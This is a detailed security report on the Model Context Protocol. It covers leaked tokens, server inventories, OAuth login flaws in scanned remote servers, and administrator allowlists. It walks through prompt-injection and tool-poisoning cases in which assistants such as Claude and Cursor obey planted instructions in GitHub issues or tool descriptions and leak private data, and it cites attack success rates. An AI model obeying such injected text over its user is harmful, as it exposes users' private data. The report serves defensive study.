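Keys can also be exposed in chat logs and sample configurations. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes tests in which Cursor and Windsurf stored conversation logs, including any keys the user had typed into the chat, in files that any account on the machine could read. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that some server owners on the public catalogue mcp.so had misunderstood a template and published their own GitHub tokens in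 the sample configuration. An attacker with such a token could change the genuine server's code instead of publishing a look-alike package.

Storing the token more securely would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because the server needed a valid token to send email and used it only for that. A token limited to sending messages would have protected the account's other functions, but the server would still have sent the copies.

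### An inventory, and what a network scan cannot find

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* advised organisations to keep an inventory of all their MCP agents and tools, with versions, patch history and known security concerns. It also recommended scanning the local network regularly for insecure or unauthorised MCP servers. Because servers can change ports, it suggested repeating the scans and comparing the results.

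A network scanner tries the addresses and ports on a company's network to find MCP servers that answer. It works well for servers that listen for connections, including those left open to the internet. Pluto Security describes `mcp-atlassian`, a server that a scan should catch, which connects to Jira and Confluence and has more than four million downloads. In its HTTP mode, it accepted connections from the whole network without a login. Anyone on the same office Wi-Fi could send it requests, which it carried out with the token of the employee running it.

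`postmark-mcp` communicated over standard input and output (`stdio`) and opened no port, so a port scan would not have found it, or any other `stdio` server. In Pluto Security's data, 57% of the devices with any MCP server ran at least one as a local process, and 14% had only local ones. A scan also misses servers that accept connections only from their own machine, and laptops that are at home during the scan.

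A scan of the local network also misses remote servers that other companies operate, but connections to them appear in logs of outgoing web traffic. In *MCP Servers Are the New Shadow IT*, the security vendor dope.security identified 56 domains of remote MCP servers in its customers' traffic, including those of the official Atlassian and Slack servers. Together, the two methods can find most remote servers, but neither finds a program that communicates with its host through a pipe on the laptop.

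The NSA prefers local servers for private data because they reduce the risk of a leak to an outside operator. This is reasonable, but it makes this gap more important by steering the most sensitive work towards servers that the NSA's scan can't detect. The NSA also recommends filtering outgoing connections to allow only specific destinations. A company that used Postmark would have had it on the list, so the filter would have allowed the malicious server to connect to it.

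A security team has to check each device to find local servers. The simplest method is to read the configuration files, but these have no standard name. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 85.2% of the applications it examined kept their server list in a file, and only 30.7% of those used the most common name, `mcp.json`. The study covers applications that developers build on MCP, but a search of laptops has the same problem. Nightfall AI saw at least twelve different AI applications starting MCP servers, and 43% of the developers in Snyk's scan used two or more AI coding tools. A list of running programs can reveal some of the servers that a file search misses, but only those running at the time of the check.

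An inventory's contents matter as much as its coverage. Pluto Security argues that a team needs to know more than server names, including which files ran, in which version, with what command and with access to what. An inventory that held only the name `postmark-mcp` would have been the same on 16 September, when the package was harmless, as on 18 September. Checking the inventory against a database of known malicious packages would not have flagged the package in time. The entry in one such database, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September, nine days after the malicious version came out.

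An inventory of devices, versions and tokens would have been most useful after the news broke. Deleting a package from npm does not remove it from machines that already have it, so each company had to find its own copies. With an inventory, a security team could have removed the program that morning, replaced the Postmark token and searched the mail log for the relevant dates, instead of asking every employee whether they had ever connected an assistant to their email.

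## A demonstration that leaked private code through GitHub's server

In May 2025, two researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, got private information out of a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. Nobody had tampered with the server, the assistant or the configuration file, whereas the theft of email through `postmark-mcp` needed a dishonest publisher.

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which their owners can make public or keep private. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. People propose changes to the code through pull requests, which anyone can read if the repository is public. GitHub's MCP server lets an assistant read issues and files, and create pull requests, with the access of the user who connected it.

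Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demo account with several private repositories and one public one, a simple Pac-Man game. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to the whole account.

1. A stranger files an issue on the Pac-Man repository. It reads like a friendly suggestion that the author deserves more recognition, and it asks for additions based on the author's other projects.
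2. The owner asks Claude to look at the open issues.
3. The server returns the text of the issues, including the stranger's.
4. Claude follows the stranger's request and reads the private repositories.
5. Claude opens a pull request on the Pac-Man repository that contains what it found.

The pull request named a private project and disclosed the demo user's salary and plans to move to South America. The leaked information was descriptions and personal details, but the server's file-reading tool works the same way on source code.

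Invariant Labs announced a "critical vulnerability" in GitHub's server, but acknowledged in the same post that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching it. The second description is more accurate, because the server gave a user's assistant an issue that the user was allowed to read, and later accepted a pull request that the user was allowed to open.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

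In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a short commentary on the demonstration, the software developer Willison identified a "lethal trifecta" of exposure to malicious instructions, access to private data, and a way to send data out. Removing any one would have stopped this leak, and GitHub's server now has settings that help limit each.

Without the stranger's issue, Claude would have had no malicious instructions to follow. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode, in which the server withholds content that people without push access (permission to change the code directly) have written in public repositories. A request for an outsider's issue returns an error, and the server leaves outsiders' comments and reviews out of its results. Private repositories are unaffected. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode*, a hands-on test from August 2026, quotes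 GitHub documentation that still describes the mode this way.

Lockdown mode suits a developer who works mainly with colleagues, but it removes the text that a maintainer needs when they want help with bug reports from the public. It may also not cover the call that lists a repository's issues, which Claude used to find the malicious text. GitHub's announcement names the calls that read a single issue or pull request but does not mention the listing call. Anyone relying on lockdown mode should test that call first.

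GitHub also added a filter that by default strips invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden passages in code blocks. The filter would not have stopped this attack, because the stranger's issue was written in ordinary, readable English.

Claude could reach the private repositories because the connection covered the whole account. GitHub lets users limit an access token to chosen repositories, and it advises users of its MCP server to give tokens only the permissions they need. With a token for the Pac-Man repository alone, Claude might still have obeyed the stranger, but it would have found nothing private to publish. The worst result would have been an unwanted pull request, which the owner could close.

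Invariant Labs considers fixed token permissions too rigid and proposes a rule, enforced by a product it sells, that limits an assistant to one repository per session. The rule would have stopped Claude at the first private repository. It would also prevent a developer from using an assistant to make one change across two repositories in the same session. The published version checks only GitHub's tools, so it doesn't cover private files that reach the assistant through another server.

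The remaining ingredient is the way out. In read-only mode, the server offers no tools that change anything, so Claude could not have opened the pull request. GitHub recommends the mode for exploring safely, and Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) presents it as an option for people who don't want to grant write permissions. Since December 2025, users can also list the individual tools they want. These lines in a configuration entry turn on lockdown mode and leave the assistant with two tools, one for reading files and one for reading issues:

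```json
"headers": {
  "X-MCP-Lockdown": "true",
  "X-MCP-Tools": "get_file_contents,issue_read"
}
```

GitHub promotes the tool list mainly as a way to save room in the model's input, and reports savings of about 60% to 90% for users who load three to ten common tools instead of the default sets. The security benefit is arguably larger, but read-only access only blocks leaks through GitHub. If the same assistant can send email, post to Slack or fetch web pages, it can still leak private data that way.

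As a separate safeguard, GitHub by default blocks passwords, tokens and keys that an assistant tries to send to a public repository through the server. This would have caught an API key in the pull request but not a salary or source code, and GitHub warns that the feature doesn't stop leaks of other data.

For the owner of the Pac-Man game, a narrower token is the simplest of these measures. Sorting bug reports requires reading strangers' text and often writing a reply, but it doesn't require access to the owner's private projects. But an organisation can't assume its developers will choose any of these settings. The two header lines above are in the user's own configuration file, and a developer who finds that an issue won't load can delete one. An allowlist of servers wouldn't have helped either, since GitHub's official server is among the first that a software company would approve.

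### The same ingredients from two servers

GitHub's server supplied all three ingredients by itself. They can also come from several servers, each of which might pass a security review on its own. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, calls this parasitic tool chaining. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined public servers and found 1,062 tools on 370 servers that such an attack could use. A person's exposure depends on which of these tools they have connected to the same assistant, which the study didn't measure.

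Invariant Labs had demonstrated an attack across servers seven weeks before the GitHub attack. In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the user has connected Cursor to a genuine server that reads and sends WhatsApp messages and to an attacker's server that offers a fact of the day.

The attack was in the fact tool's description, so it worked even though the model never called the tool. Besides promising a fact, the description told the model to send every WhatsApp message to a different phone number and include the user's recent chats, giving an invented technical reason. When the user asked Cursor to send a message, the model filled in the WhatsApp tool's inputs as instructed, and the genuine WhatsApp server delivered the chat history to the attacker.

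Sandboxing the fact server would not have stopped the attack, because that server only described a tool. WhatsApp's encryption didn't stop it either, since the attacker was the recipient.

Invariant Labs then repeated the attack without a malicious server. Its researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, and Cursor leaked the user's contacts after listing the chats. The original text failed until the researchers adapted it to the format the server uses to return messages. They suspect that models give less weight to tool results than to tool definitions.

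### Tool poisoning, and definitions that change after approval

Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" for attacks like the one that used the fact tool. The first example in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) was a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description included instructions for the model to read the user's private SSH key and Cursor's MCP configuration file, which often holds credentials for other servers, and to pass both in an extra input field. Many hosts show users only a shortened description, while the model receives the full text.

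Another example made Cursor send the user's email to the attacker, regardless of the recipient the user had named. The result resembles the `postmark-mcp` theft, but here the email server was not malicious. The model entered the attacker's address, so a host could show that address to the user along with the other inputs.

A server can also change its definitions after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the fact server started with a harmless description and switched to the malicious one on its second launch. Cursor did not alert the user. The check that Cursor added after MCPoison covers only the configuration entry, so it would not catch a rug pull. Invariant Labs advises hosts to pin definitions by storing a fingerprint of the approved text and comparing it with the current text before each use.

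The official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, can't show how often this happens, because it doesn't record tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured changes in what it does record. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6%, something had changed while every identifier stayed the same, though most of these servers had only reworded the description in their catalogue entry. The more worrying group is the 4.2% that kept their name and moved their remote endpoint to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but a client that had already installed the server would have received no notice of a move, even a hostile one.

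Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for poisoned tool definitions and found none. Crude tool poisoning therefore seems to be rare among published servers, however well it works in demonstrations. But the scan may have missed some cases because it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories and searched for known patterns of wording. The operator of a remote server may also run code that differs from the published version.

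### Success rates in controlled tests

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often it does. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured tool poisoning in *MCPTox*, using 353 genuine tools from 45 real servers. In each of 1,348 test cases, they added one poisoned definition to a server's genuine tools, gave the model an ordinary request such as creating a file, and recorded which tool it tried to call. This imitates a user who has connected one trusted server and one hostile one. An attack counted as successful only if the model tried to use a genuine tool to carry out the instruction hidden in the poisoned definition, for example by reading a private key.

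Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%. Some of the results:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning on | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning off | 23.7% |
| Mistral | 8.3% |

The same Qwen model was more than twice as vulnerable with its reasoning mode on. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), which tested ten assistants with 405 tools and 2,000 attacks, also found that stronger models were more vulnerable, and attributed this to their skill at calling tools and following instructions. A low rate in the table therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is cautious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate in *MCPTox*, at less than 3% of attacks. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction without refusing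 it.

Altering a call the user had requested, for example by changing an email's recipient, worked in 46.7% of cases on average. Getting the model to take an additional action in the background worked in 26.7%.

The trade press often repeats a higher figure, a 78.3% success rate with five connected servers. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), a VentureBeat article, credits the figure to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It links to *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a blog post by the vendor Cycode, which also credits Unit 42. But Unit 42's article on MCP attacks describes three attacks through sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model, and reports no success rates.

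The figure appears in Maloyan and Namiot's *Breaking the Protocol* (2026). The paper cites Unit 42 on another point, which may explain the misattribution. Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios, most adapted from two existing benchmarks, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In one test they varied the number of connected servers, with the attacker always controlling one. Attacks succeeded in 47.8% of cases with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five.

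A rising rate is consistent with the three ingredients, because each additional server can contribute private data or a way to send it out. The exact numbers are less trustworthy, because the published table doesn't split them by model or give the number of scenarios behind each. The study also seems inconsistent about defences. In one table, asking the user before data passes between servers lowers the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 31.7%, and forbidding such transfers lowers it to 8.7%. Elsewhere, Maloyan and Namiot report 8.7% for their proposed extension to MCP, although it asks the user by default.

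Grading is another source of error. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their own earlier experiment on four small open models. Their grading program could record a successful attack only when the run included a poisoned definition, and it didn't check whether the model had done anything unauthorised. When they regraded the runs by behaviour alone, 58 supposed attacks turned out to be ordinary completed tasks, leaving three real transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding. The 10,200 recorded runs were also repeats of only 180 different requests.

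None of these experiments included a model released in 2026, so the rates aren't estimates for current assistants. The most recent models appear in *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), which measured how many tasks models completed during an attack. GPT-5 completed 45.85% of its tasks without an attack and 15.92% under attack, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 31.13% to 10.20%. A user would notice a failed task, but the failure doesn't mean that the attacker succeeded.

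### What approval prompts add

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. The owner of the Pac-Man game had asked about issues in a public repository, so a request to open a private one should have looked odd. The owner could also have read the salary in the text of the pull request before it was submitted. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the attack by checking each action carefully, but that the researchers suspect many choose "always allow". That choice is understandable because going through a list of issues takes a series of calls, nearly all of them harmless.

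An approval prompt also has to show the user what is being sent and to whom. In the WhatsApp demonstration, Cursor's dialog appeared to show a short greeting, addressed to a phone number with no name. The same message contained the stolen chats, but the user would have had to scroll right to see them. In the test with the adding tool, the dialog hid the SSH key completely.

In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, asking the user before data crossed between servers reduced the share of tasks completed from 94.2% to 87.4%. Forbidding all such transfers reduced it to 61.8%. The security gains from asking depend on users reading the prompts carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot warn that people may click "Allow" out of habit.

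A sensible compromise is to approve the reading tools permanently and keep the prompt for every call that writes or sends something. In the GitHub demonstration, the owner would then have seen only a few prompts, and the one for the pull request would have included the private details.

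## A scan of 7,973 remote servers on the public internet

In the GitHub and WhatsApp attacks, an assistant misused access that its user had given it. An attacker can also contact a remote server without going through an assistant, and the server's login then determines what the attacker can do. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, examined these logins across the public internet in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026).

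### How 28,715 candidates became 7,973 servers

The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines instead of web pages, for traces typical of MCP, such as the string `tools/list`, and excluded ordinary websites. After they merged results with the same IP address and port, 28,715 candidates remained. A script then sent each candidate the opening handshake that MCP used at the time and kept the 7,973 that replied like an MCP server. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

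The total counts network addresses, and one service can have several. The researchers later checked 1,118 of the servers by hand and found 387 duplicates. The search engines also miss servers on private networks, so a copy of `mcp-atlassian` open to everyone on an office Wi-Fi would not appear. Anyone repeating the scan today would need a different probe, because the July 2026 revision removed the handshake.

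| How the server checked callers | Servers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No login | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The share of servers without a login may be somewhat too high. The script kept only servers that answered in MCP's message format, and a protected server may reject an unauthenticated request with an error that isn't in that format.

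OAuth is much more common in this scan than in Skverer's count of GitHub projects, where 8.5% used it. Many of those projects are local servers, which under the specification should read credentials from the environment instead of using OAuth.

Zhou and colleagues checked a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. They don't give the size of the selection, so readers can't estimate from it how many of the 3,233 are dangerous. One dangerous server belonged to a company's customer management system, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and had left out the login by mistake. The researchers reported the flaw, which received the number CVE-2025-61510.

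Rules on employees' laptops would not have protected these records, since a stranger would connect with their own software. The company needed a login on the server or a firewall in front of it. It could have found the problem itself by listing the MCP servers reachable at its public addresses and calling each one without a token.

### Logging in to a remote server with OAuth

When a developer connects a coding assistant to the remote issue tracker from the earlier configuration example, the exchange involves the client, the browser, the tracker's MCP server and a login server. The login server, called the "authorization server" in OAuth, checks who the developer is and issues access tokens. The tracker's owner can run it or leave it to another company.

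Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the login rules in the current specification, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and returns the address of a document that names its login server.
2. The client reads the document and fetches the login server's description, which lists the web addresses for logging in and for collecting tokens.
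3. The client obtains a client ID, the identifier by which the login server recognises it.
4. The client generates a random secret and computes a fingerprint of it. It then opens the login page in the developer's browser, passing along the client ID, the fingerprint, the MCP server it wants to use, and a redirect address to which the browser should deliver the result.
5. The developer logs in and approves the request on a consent page.
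6. The login server sends the browser to the redirect address with a one-time code. For a program on a laptop, that address usually points back to the laptop.
7. The client sends the code and the original secret to the login server. The login server computes the fingerprint again, compares it with the earlier one and returns an access token.
8. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must check that the token is meant for it and not for some other server.

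The secret and its fingerprint form a safeguard called PKCE. An attacker may intercept the one-time code as it passes through the browser, but can't use it without the secret that the client kept.

When the MCP server refuses a request, it can also list the permissions it needs. A well-designed tracker would first ask for permission to read tickets, and for permission to write only when the developer wants to close one. The client then repeats the login to get the wider set of permissions.

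### How an unknown client registers itself

On most websites that use OAuth, a developer registers an application by hand before anyone can log in through it. This works badly for MCP, where any of dozens of hosts may connect to any of thousands of servers whose developers don't know the host exists.

Many login servers therefore offer open registration, formally Dynamic Client Registration. A program sends a few details about itself to a public address and receives a client ID. An invented request might look like this:

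```json
{
  "client_name": "Coding Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

The program chooses both values. An attacker can send the same name with a redirect address on their own website:

```json
{
  "client_name": "Coding Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://attacker.example/callback"]
}
```

If the login server accepts this, the attacker builds a link to the genuine login page and sends it to a victim. The victim logs in and approves a request from "Coding Assistant", and the login server delivers the one-time code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token.

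PKCE does not stop this attack, because the attacker's program generated the secret. Checking the redirect address against the registered one does not stop it either, because the attacker registered it properly. An allowlist on the victim's laptop has no effect on a link that opens in a browser, and the victim may never have used MCP. The victim could notice the attack only on the consent page, and only if the page shows the redirect address.

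Zhou and colleagues found this weakness (CVE-2026-26390) in a server that gives AI coding tools access to an application's error reports. Open registration also burdens operators. According to GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)*, a proposal for changing the code-hosting company's own MCP server, the login server must keep an ever-growing database of clients and trust whatever information they supply about themselves.

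### Acting on an upstream account, and the confused deputy

Many MCP servers need access to an account that the user has elsewhere. Notion's MCP server, for example, reads a user's pages through Notion's regular API. During login, the MCP server redirects the user's browser to the upstream service (here, Notion), where the user logs in and approves access. The upstream service returns a code, which the MCP server exchanges for an upstream token. The MCP server stores this token and issues a separate one to the client.

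Every later request uses both tokens. The client's token identifies the caller to the MCP server, and the stored token lets the server act on that person's upstream account. The specification forbids the server to pass the client's token upstream. Model Context Protocol's security guidance gives several reasons, including that the upstream service's logs could show the wrong caller and that a thief could use a stolen token through the server.

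This arrangement allows an old kind of attack, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate authority for the outsider's benefit. The tricked program is called a confused deputy. Suppose Priya works for a company that stores its documents with an online service, and an MCP server gives AI assistants access to them.

1. Priya connects her assistant. The document service asks whether she allows the MCP server to read her documents, and she agrees. The service leaves a cookie in her browser so that it need not ask again.
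2. An attacker registers a program of their own with the MCP server, using a redirect address on the attacker's website, and sends Priya a link that starts a login.
3. Priya clicks the link. The document service recognises the cookie, skips the consent page and returns a code to the MCP server.
4. The MCP server completes the login and sends its own code to the redirect address of the client that asked, which is the attacker's.
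5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and reads Priya's documents through the MCP server.

The document service identifies the MCP server by one fixed client ID, whichever assistant is using it. Priya's earlier approval of the MCP server therefore also covered the attacker's program, which she had never seen.

Model Context Protocol's guidance lists four conditions that must all hold for the attack to work: the fixed client ID, open registration at the MCP server, the consent cookie, and no separate approval for each client. The MCP server's operator can always remove the last condition. The server must ask the user to approve each new client before sending the browser upstream, on a page that shows the client's name, the permissions it wants and the redirect address. Operators of gateways that hold tokens for many upstream accounts have the same duty, and more accounts are at risk.

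### Testing 119 logins

Zhou and colleagues next tested how well servers carried out the OAuth login. Their tools needed to register automatically, so the team started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised open registration.

| Step in the selection | Servers |
| --- | --- |
| Servers with OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertised open registration | 1,118 |
| Removed as duplicates | 387 |
| Removed because they needed no login after all | 32 |
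| Removed because registration did not exist at the advertised address | 50 |
| Removed after connection or execution failures | 207 |
| Removed because strict company access controls kept the testers out | 316 |
| Removed because they returned a result before the user did anything | 7 |
| Tested | 119 |

The researchers used GitHub Copilot in VS Code as the client and recorded its traffic. Some flaws were visible in the recorded traffic. To find others, they altered requests, for instance by replacing the redirect address or removing PKCE, and checked whether the login server accepted them. They used their own accounts and stopped before reaching anyone else's data. They reviewed the tool's 379 alerts by hand, confirming 325 and rejecting 54, and found one flaw that it had missed.

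Each of the 119 servers had at least one flaw.

| Flaw | Servers |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 |
| The login works without PKCE or with a weakened form of it | 81 |
| The consent page does not show the redirect address | 72 |
| The login server accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| The login server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
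| The MCP server uses PKCE with the client but not upstream | 12 |
| An attacker can change a redirect address carried inside the upstream login | 7 |
| The same one-time code works twice | 6 |
| The value that ties a login to the user's browser is missing or easy to guess | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, but Zhou and colleagues report a total of 325 and don't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the overall findings.

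Registration flaws, meaning that a server accepts any redirect address or an unregistered client ID, affected 115 servers, or 96.6% of those tested. Much of this figure is due to selection, because the researchers excluded all 1,310 servers without open registration before testing. A stranger cannot register a malicious redirect address on those servers. Even if all of the other 1,118 had these flaws, that would be at most 46% of the OAuth servers in the scan. The test does show that operators who offer open registration almost never restrict redirect addresses.

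The selection probably makes the other percentages look worse too, because the 316 servers that kept the testers out are likely to include some of the best protected. The 119 tested servers are also only 4.9% of the OAuth servers. Zhou and colleagues limit their percentages to the tested group, but their abstract refers more broadly to "pervasive authentication weaknesses in the MCP ecosystem". The tested servers still matter most to an outside attacker, who, like the testers, looks for servers that let strangers register.

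Flawed OAuth logins are common outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 ordinary OAuth login services, which found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed and that 43% of those supporting PKCE let an attacker weaken it. Finding at least one flaw in each server tested is therefore close to normal for OAuth. The large number of servers that accept any client from anyone looks more specific to MCP.

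Many of the flaws do no harm alone. For example, a login without PKCE matters only if an attacker can get hold of a one-time code. On one server, which let assistants edit documents and projects in an online workspace, an attacker could leave out PKCE and put their own redirect address in a link. A victim who approved the request gave the attacker the code and control of the account (CVE-2025-69898).

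Another server, for managing databases, had a weakness in its upstream login. It put the client's redirect address in a field that passed through the user's browser, and did not check whether anyone had changed it. An attacker could replace the address, send the altered link to a victim, and receive the victim's code. The server could have stored the address itself and sent only a random reference to it.

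### From no login rules to the July 2026 revision

The first version of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2024), left authentication out of the core specification and let clients and servers agree on their own methods. Model Context Protocol (2025) added the first authentication rules in March 2025, and every revision since has changed them.

| Revision | Main change to the login rules |
| --- | --- |
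| November 2024 | None exist |
| March 2025 | OAuth for remote servers, with PKCE for all clients and open registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Each token is tied to one MCP server, so that a malicious server cannot collect tokens for others |
| November 2025 | Metadata documents become the recommended way for unknown clients to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which login server answered; open registration is deprecated |

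Login itself is still optional in the July 2026 revision, so the 3,233 open servers break no rule.

In March 2025, the project "strongly" recommended open registration, because clients can't know every server in advance and users would find manual registration a nuisance. The most common flaw in the scan therefore comes from a feature that server makers had adopted on the project's advice. The March rules required servers to validate redirect addresses, but a server that only compares an address with the registered one will accept any address that someone has registered for themselves.

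Metadata documents replace the registration request with a file. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the maker of a host publishes a document on its website with the host's name and permitted redirect addresses. The document's web address serves as the client ID. The login server fetches the document and must refuse any redirect address that isn't in it. An attacker can copy the name of a well-known assistant but can't add an address to the file on the assistant maker's website. *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, from the login vendor Descope, explains that a client's identity now depends on control of a domain.

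Attackers can still publish a document on their own domain. Model Context Protocol's proposal for the scheme lets login servers accept any domain or only trusted ones, and a server that accepts every domain still depends on users reading the consent page. The scheme also can't verify which program on a laptop is listening at a local redirect address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* therefore requires the consent page to show where the login result will go, and recommends an extra warning when the only destination is the user's own machine. It also warns that the scheme creates a new risk, because a login server that fetches any address a stranger gives it may send requests to machines inside its operator's network.

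The July revision deprecates open registration in favour of these documents but doesn't remove it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), only a revision released on or after 28 July 2027 can remove it. Until then, a login server that accepts any redirect address can continue to do so.

The other main change in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) addresses mix-ups between login servers. An assistant may be connected to dozens of MCP servers that use different login servers, one of which an attacker controls. The attacker tries to make the client believe that a code from a legitimate login server came from the attacker's, so that the client sends the code there to exchange it. Under the new rules, the client records the login server's identifier before it opens the browser. It then compares that identifier with the one in the response and discards the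 response if they differ.

The protection is incomplete because login servers "should" include their identifier but are not required to. If a server omits the identifier and has not announced that it sends one, the client proceeds anyway. The project expects to make the identifier compulsory in a later revision.

The July changes address two of the nine flaws the scan measured. Metadata documents address the 114 servers that registered any redirect address, if their operators turn off open registration and choose which domains to trust. They also address the 12 that accepted an unregistered client ID, because the login server has to find a matching document. The nine flaws did not include the mix-up attack, so the study does not show how many servers or clients it affected.

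The specification already covered most of the rest. Model Context Protocol (2025), the version in force when Zhou and colleagues published their study in May 2026, required clients to use PKCE and login servers to match redirect addresses exactly. Requirements on clients can fail because an attacker who writes their own link can leave PKCE out. The login server therefore has to refuse requests without PKCE, and 81 of the 119 didn't. Zhou and colleagues asked for stricter wording on this point, but the list of changes for July contains none.

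The revision also gives server makers a new way to repeat the mistake found in the seven servers with an alterable redirect address. When a server needs more information during a tool call, it can now send the client a block of data that the client returns with its next attempt. Descope warns that if this block describes an unfinished login and the server doesn't protect it against editing, an attacker can rewrite the login's terms.

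All of the scan's percentages date from before the July changes to the specification, and a server benefits from those changes only after its operator updates it.

### Akamai's review of the connections behind the login

Even a perfect OAuth login only determines who may call a tool, not how the server handles the call. In 2026 Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, presented a review of about 300 official MCP servers. It had used an AI-supported tool to examine how they check callers and send commands to the systems behind them. It published flaws in three MCP servers for databases.

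| Server | Login when Akamai examined it | What an attacker could do | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apache Doris | Yes | Run any command on the database | Repaired in December 2025 |
| Apache Pinot | None over HTTP | Read any table, with a possible takeover of the database | StarTree, its maker, added an optional login in October 2025 |
| Alibaba RDS | None | Read table names and database structure | Alibaba declined to repair it |

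The Doris server had the most elaborate protection. It checked the caller's token, gave each user a clearance level and inspected every database query before running it. But the query tool also took a database name as a separate input, which the server added to the front of the query without checking it. An attacker could put a complete database command in the name field. The inspection covered only the first part of the combined text, so the rest went through.

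This attack requires access to a logged-in client. Prompt injection can provide that access because the assistant's calls carry its user's valid token.

Pinot's server had no login over HTTP and accepted connections from any network that could reach it. Its only check on queries was that they began with `SELECT`, the database command for reading data. The flaw, CVE-2026-49257, received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Two weeks after Akamai contacted it, StarTree added an optional OAuth login, which keeps out anyone without an account if the operator turns it on. Akamai reports that the weak query check is still in the code, so people and assistants with an account could still attack the server.

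Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem. They are about 1% of the roughly 300 it reviewed, and Akamai doesn't say how many others had lesser faults, so its review doesn't show how common weak connections are. It does show that an official name and a working login don't protect the database if the server doesn't check each input. Akamai also recommends giving the server as few database rights as possible. With an account that could only read a few reporting tables, the Doris server would still have passed along the attacker's command, but the database would have refused to change or delete anything.

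## Restricting servers on the user's machine in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot

A company can decide which servers its developers' assistants may use, even though it can't fix the logins and input checks of servers that other people run. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot both follow rules that an administrator sets and an ordinary user can't override. Their main settings have the same names, `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`, but work differently in several ways.

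### A fixed set of servers in Claude Code

The strictest option in Claude Code is a file named `managed-mcp.json` in a system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux. Writing to that folder requires administrator rights. Companies usually install the file through the software that manages their laptops, such as Jamf or Microsoft Intune. The file has the same format as a project's `.mcp.json`.

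While the file is present, Claude Code loads only the company's servers and a few that reach it by other routes. Users can't add their own with a command, a project file or a plugin, and Claude Code stops fetching connectors from their claude.ai accounts. An empty list in the file turns MCP off almost completely.

An administrator can check the file by trying to add a made-up server on a managed laptop. According to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, Claude Code should refuse before it contacts the address. Servers that developers configured earlier stop loading at the next session, without a message explaining why.

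Every user of the machine can read the file, so it shouldn't contain API keys. An entry can instead refer to a variable in each user's environment, or the user can sign in with OAuth.

A less restrictive setting, `managedMcpServers`, gives every user a list of remote servers and lets them keep their own. Its entries can't specify a program to run.

### The order in which Claude Code checks a server

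The allowlist (`allowedMcpServers`) and the denylist (`deniedMcpServers`) filter the servers that users add. They install nothing themselves. Claude Code applies them before it loads a server, and again when a user reconnects one:

1. It combines the lists from all settings files, including the user's own.
2. It checks the denylist. If any entry matches, the server doesn't load, and no other setting can override that.
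3. It checks the allowlist. If no allowlist exists, the server loads. Otherwise the server has to match an entry.

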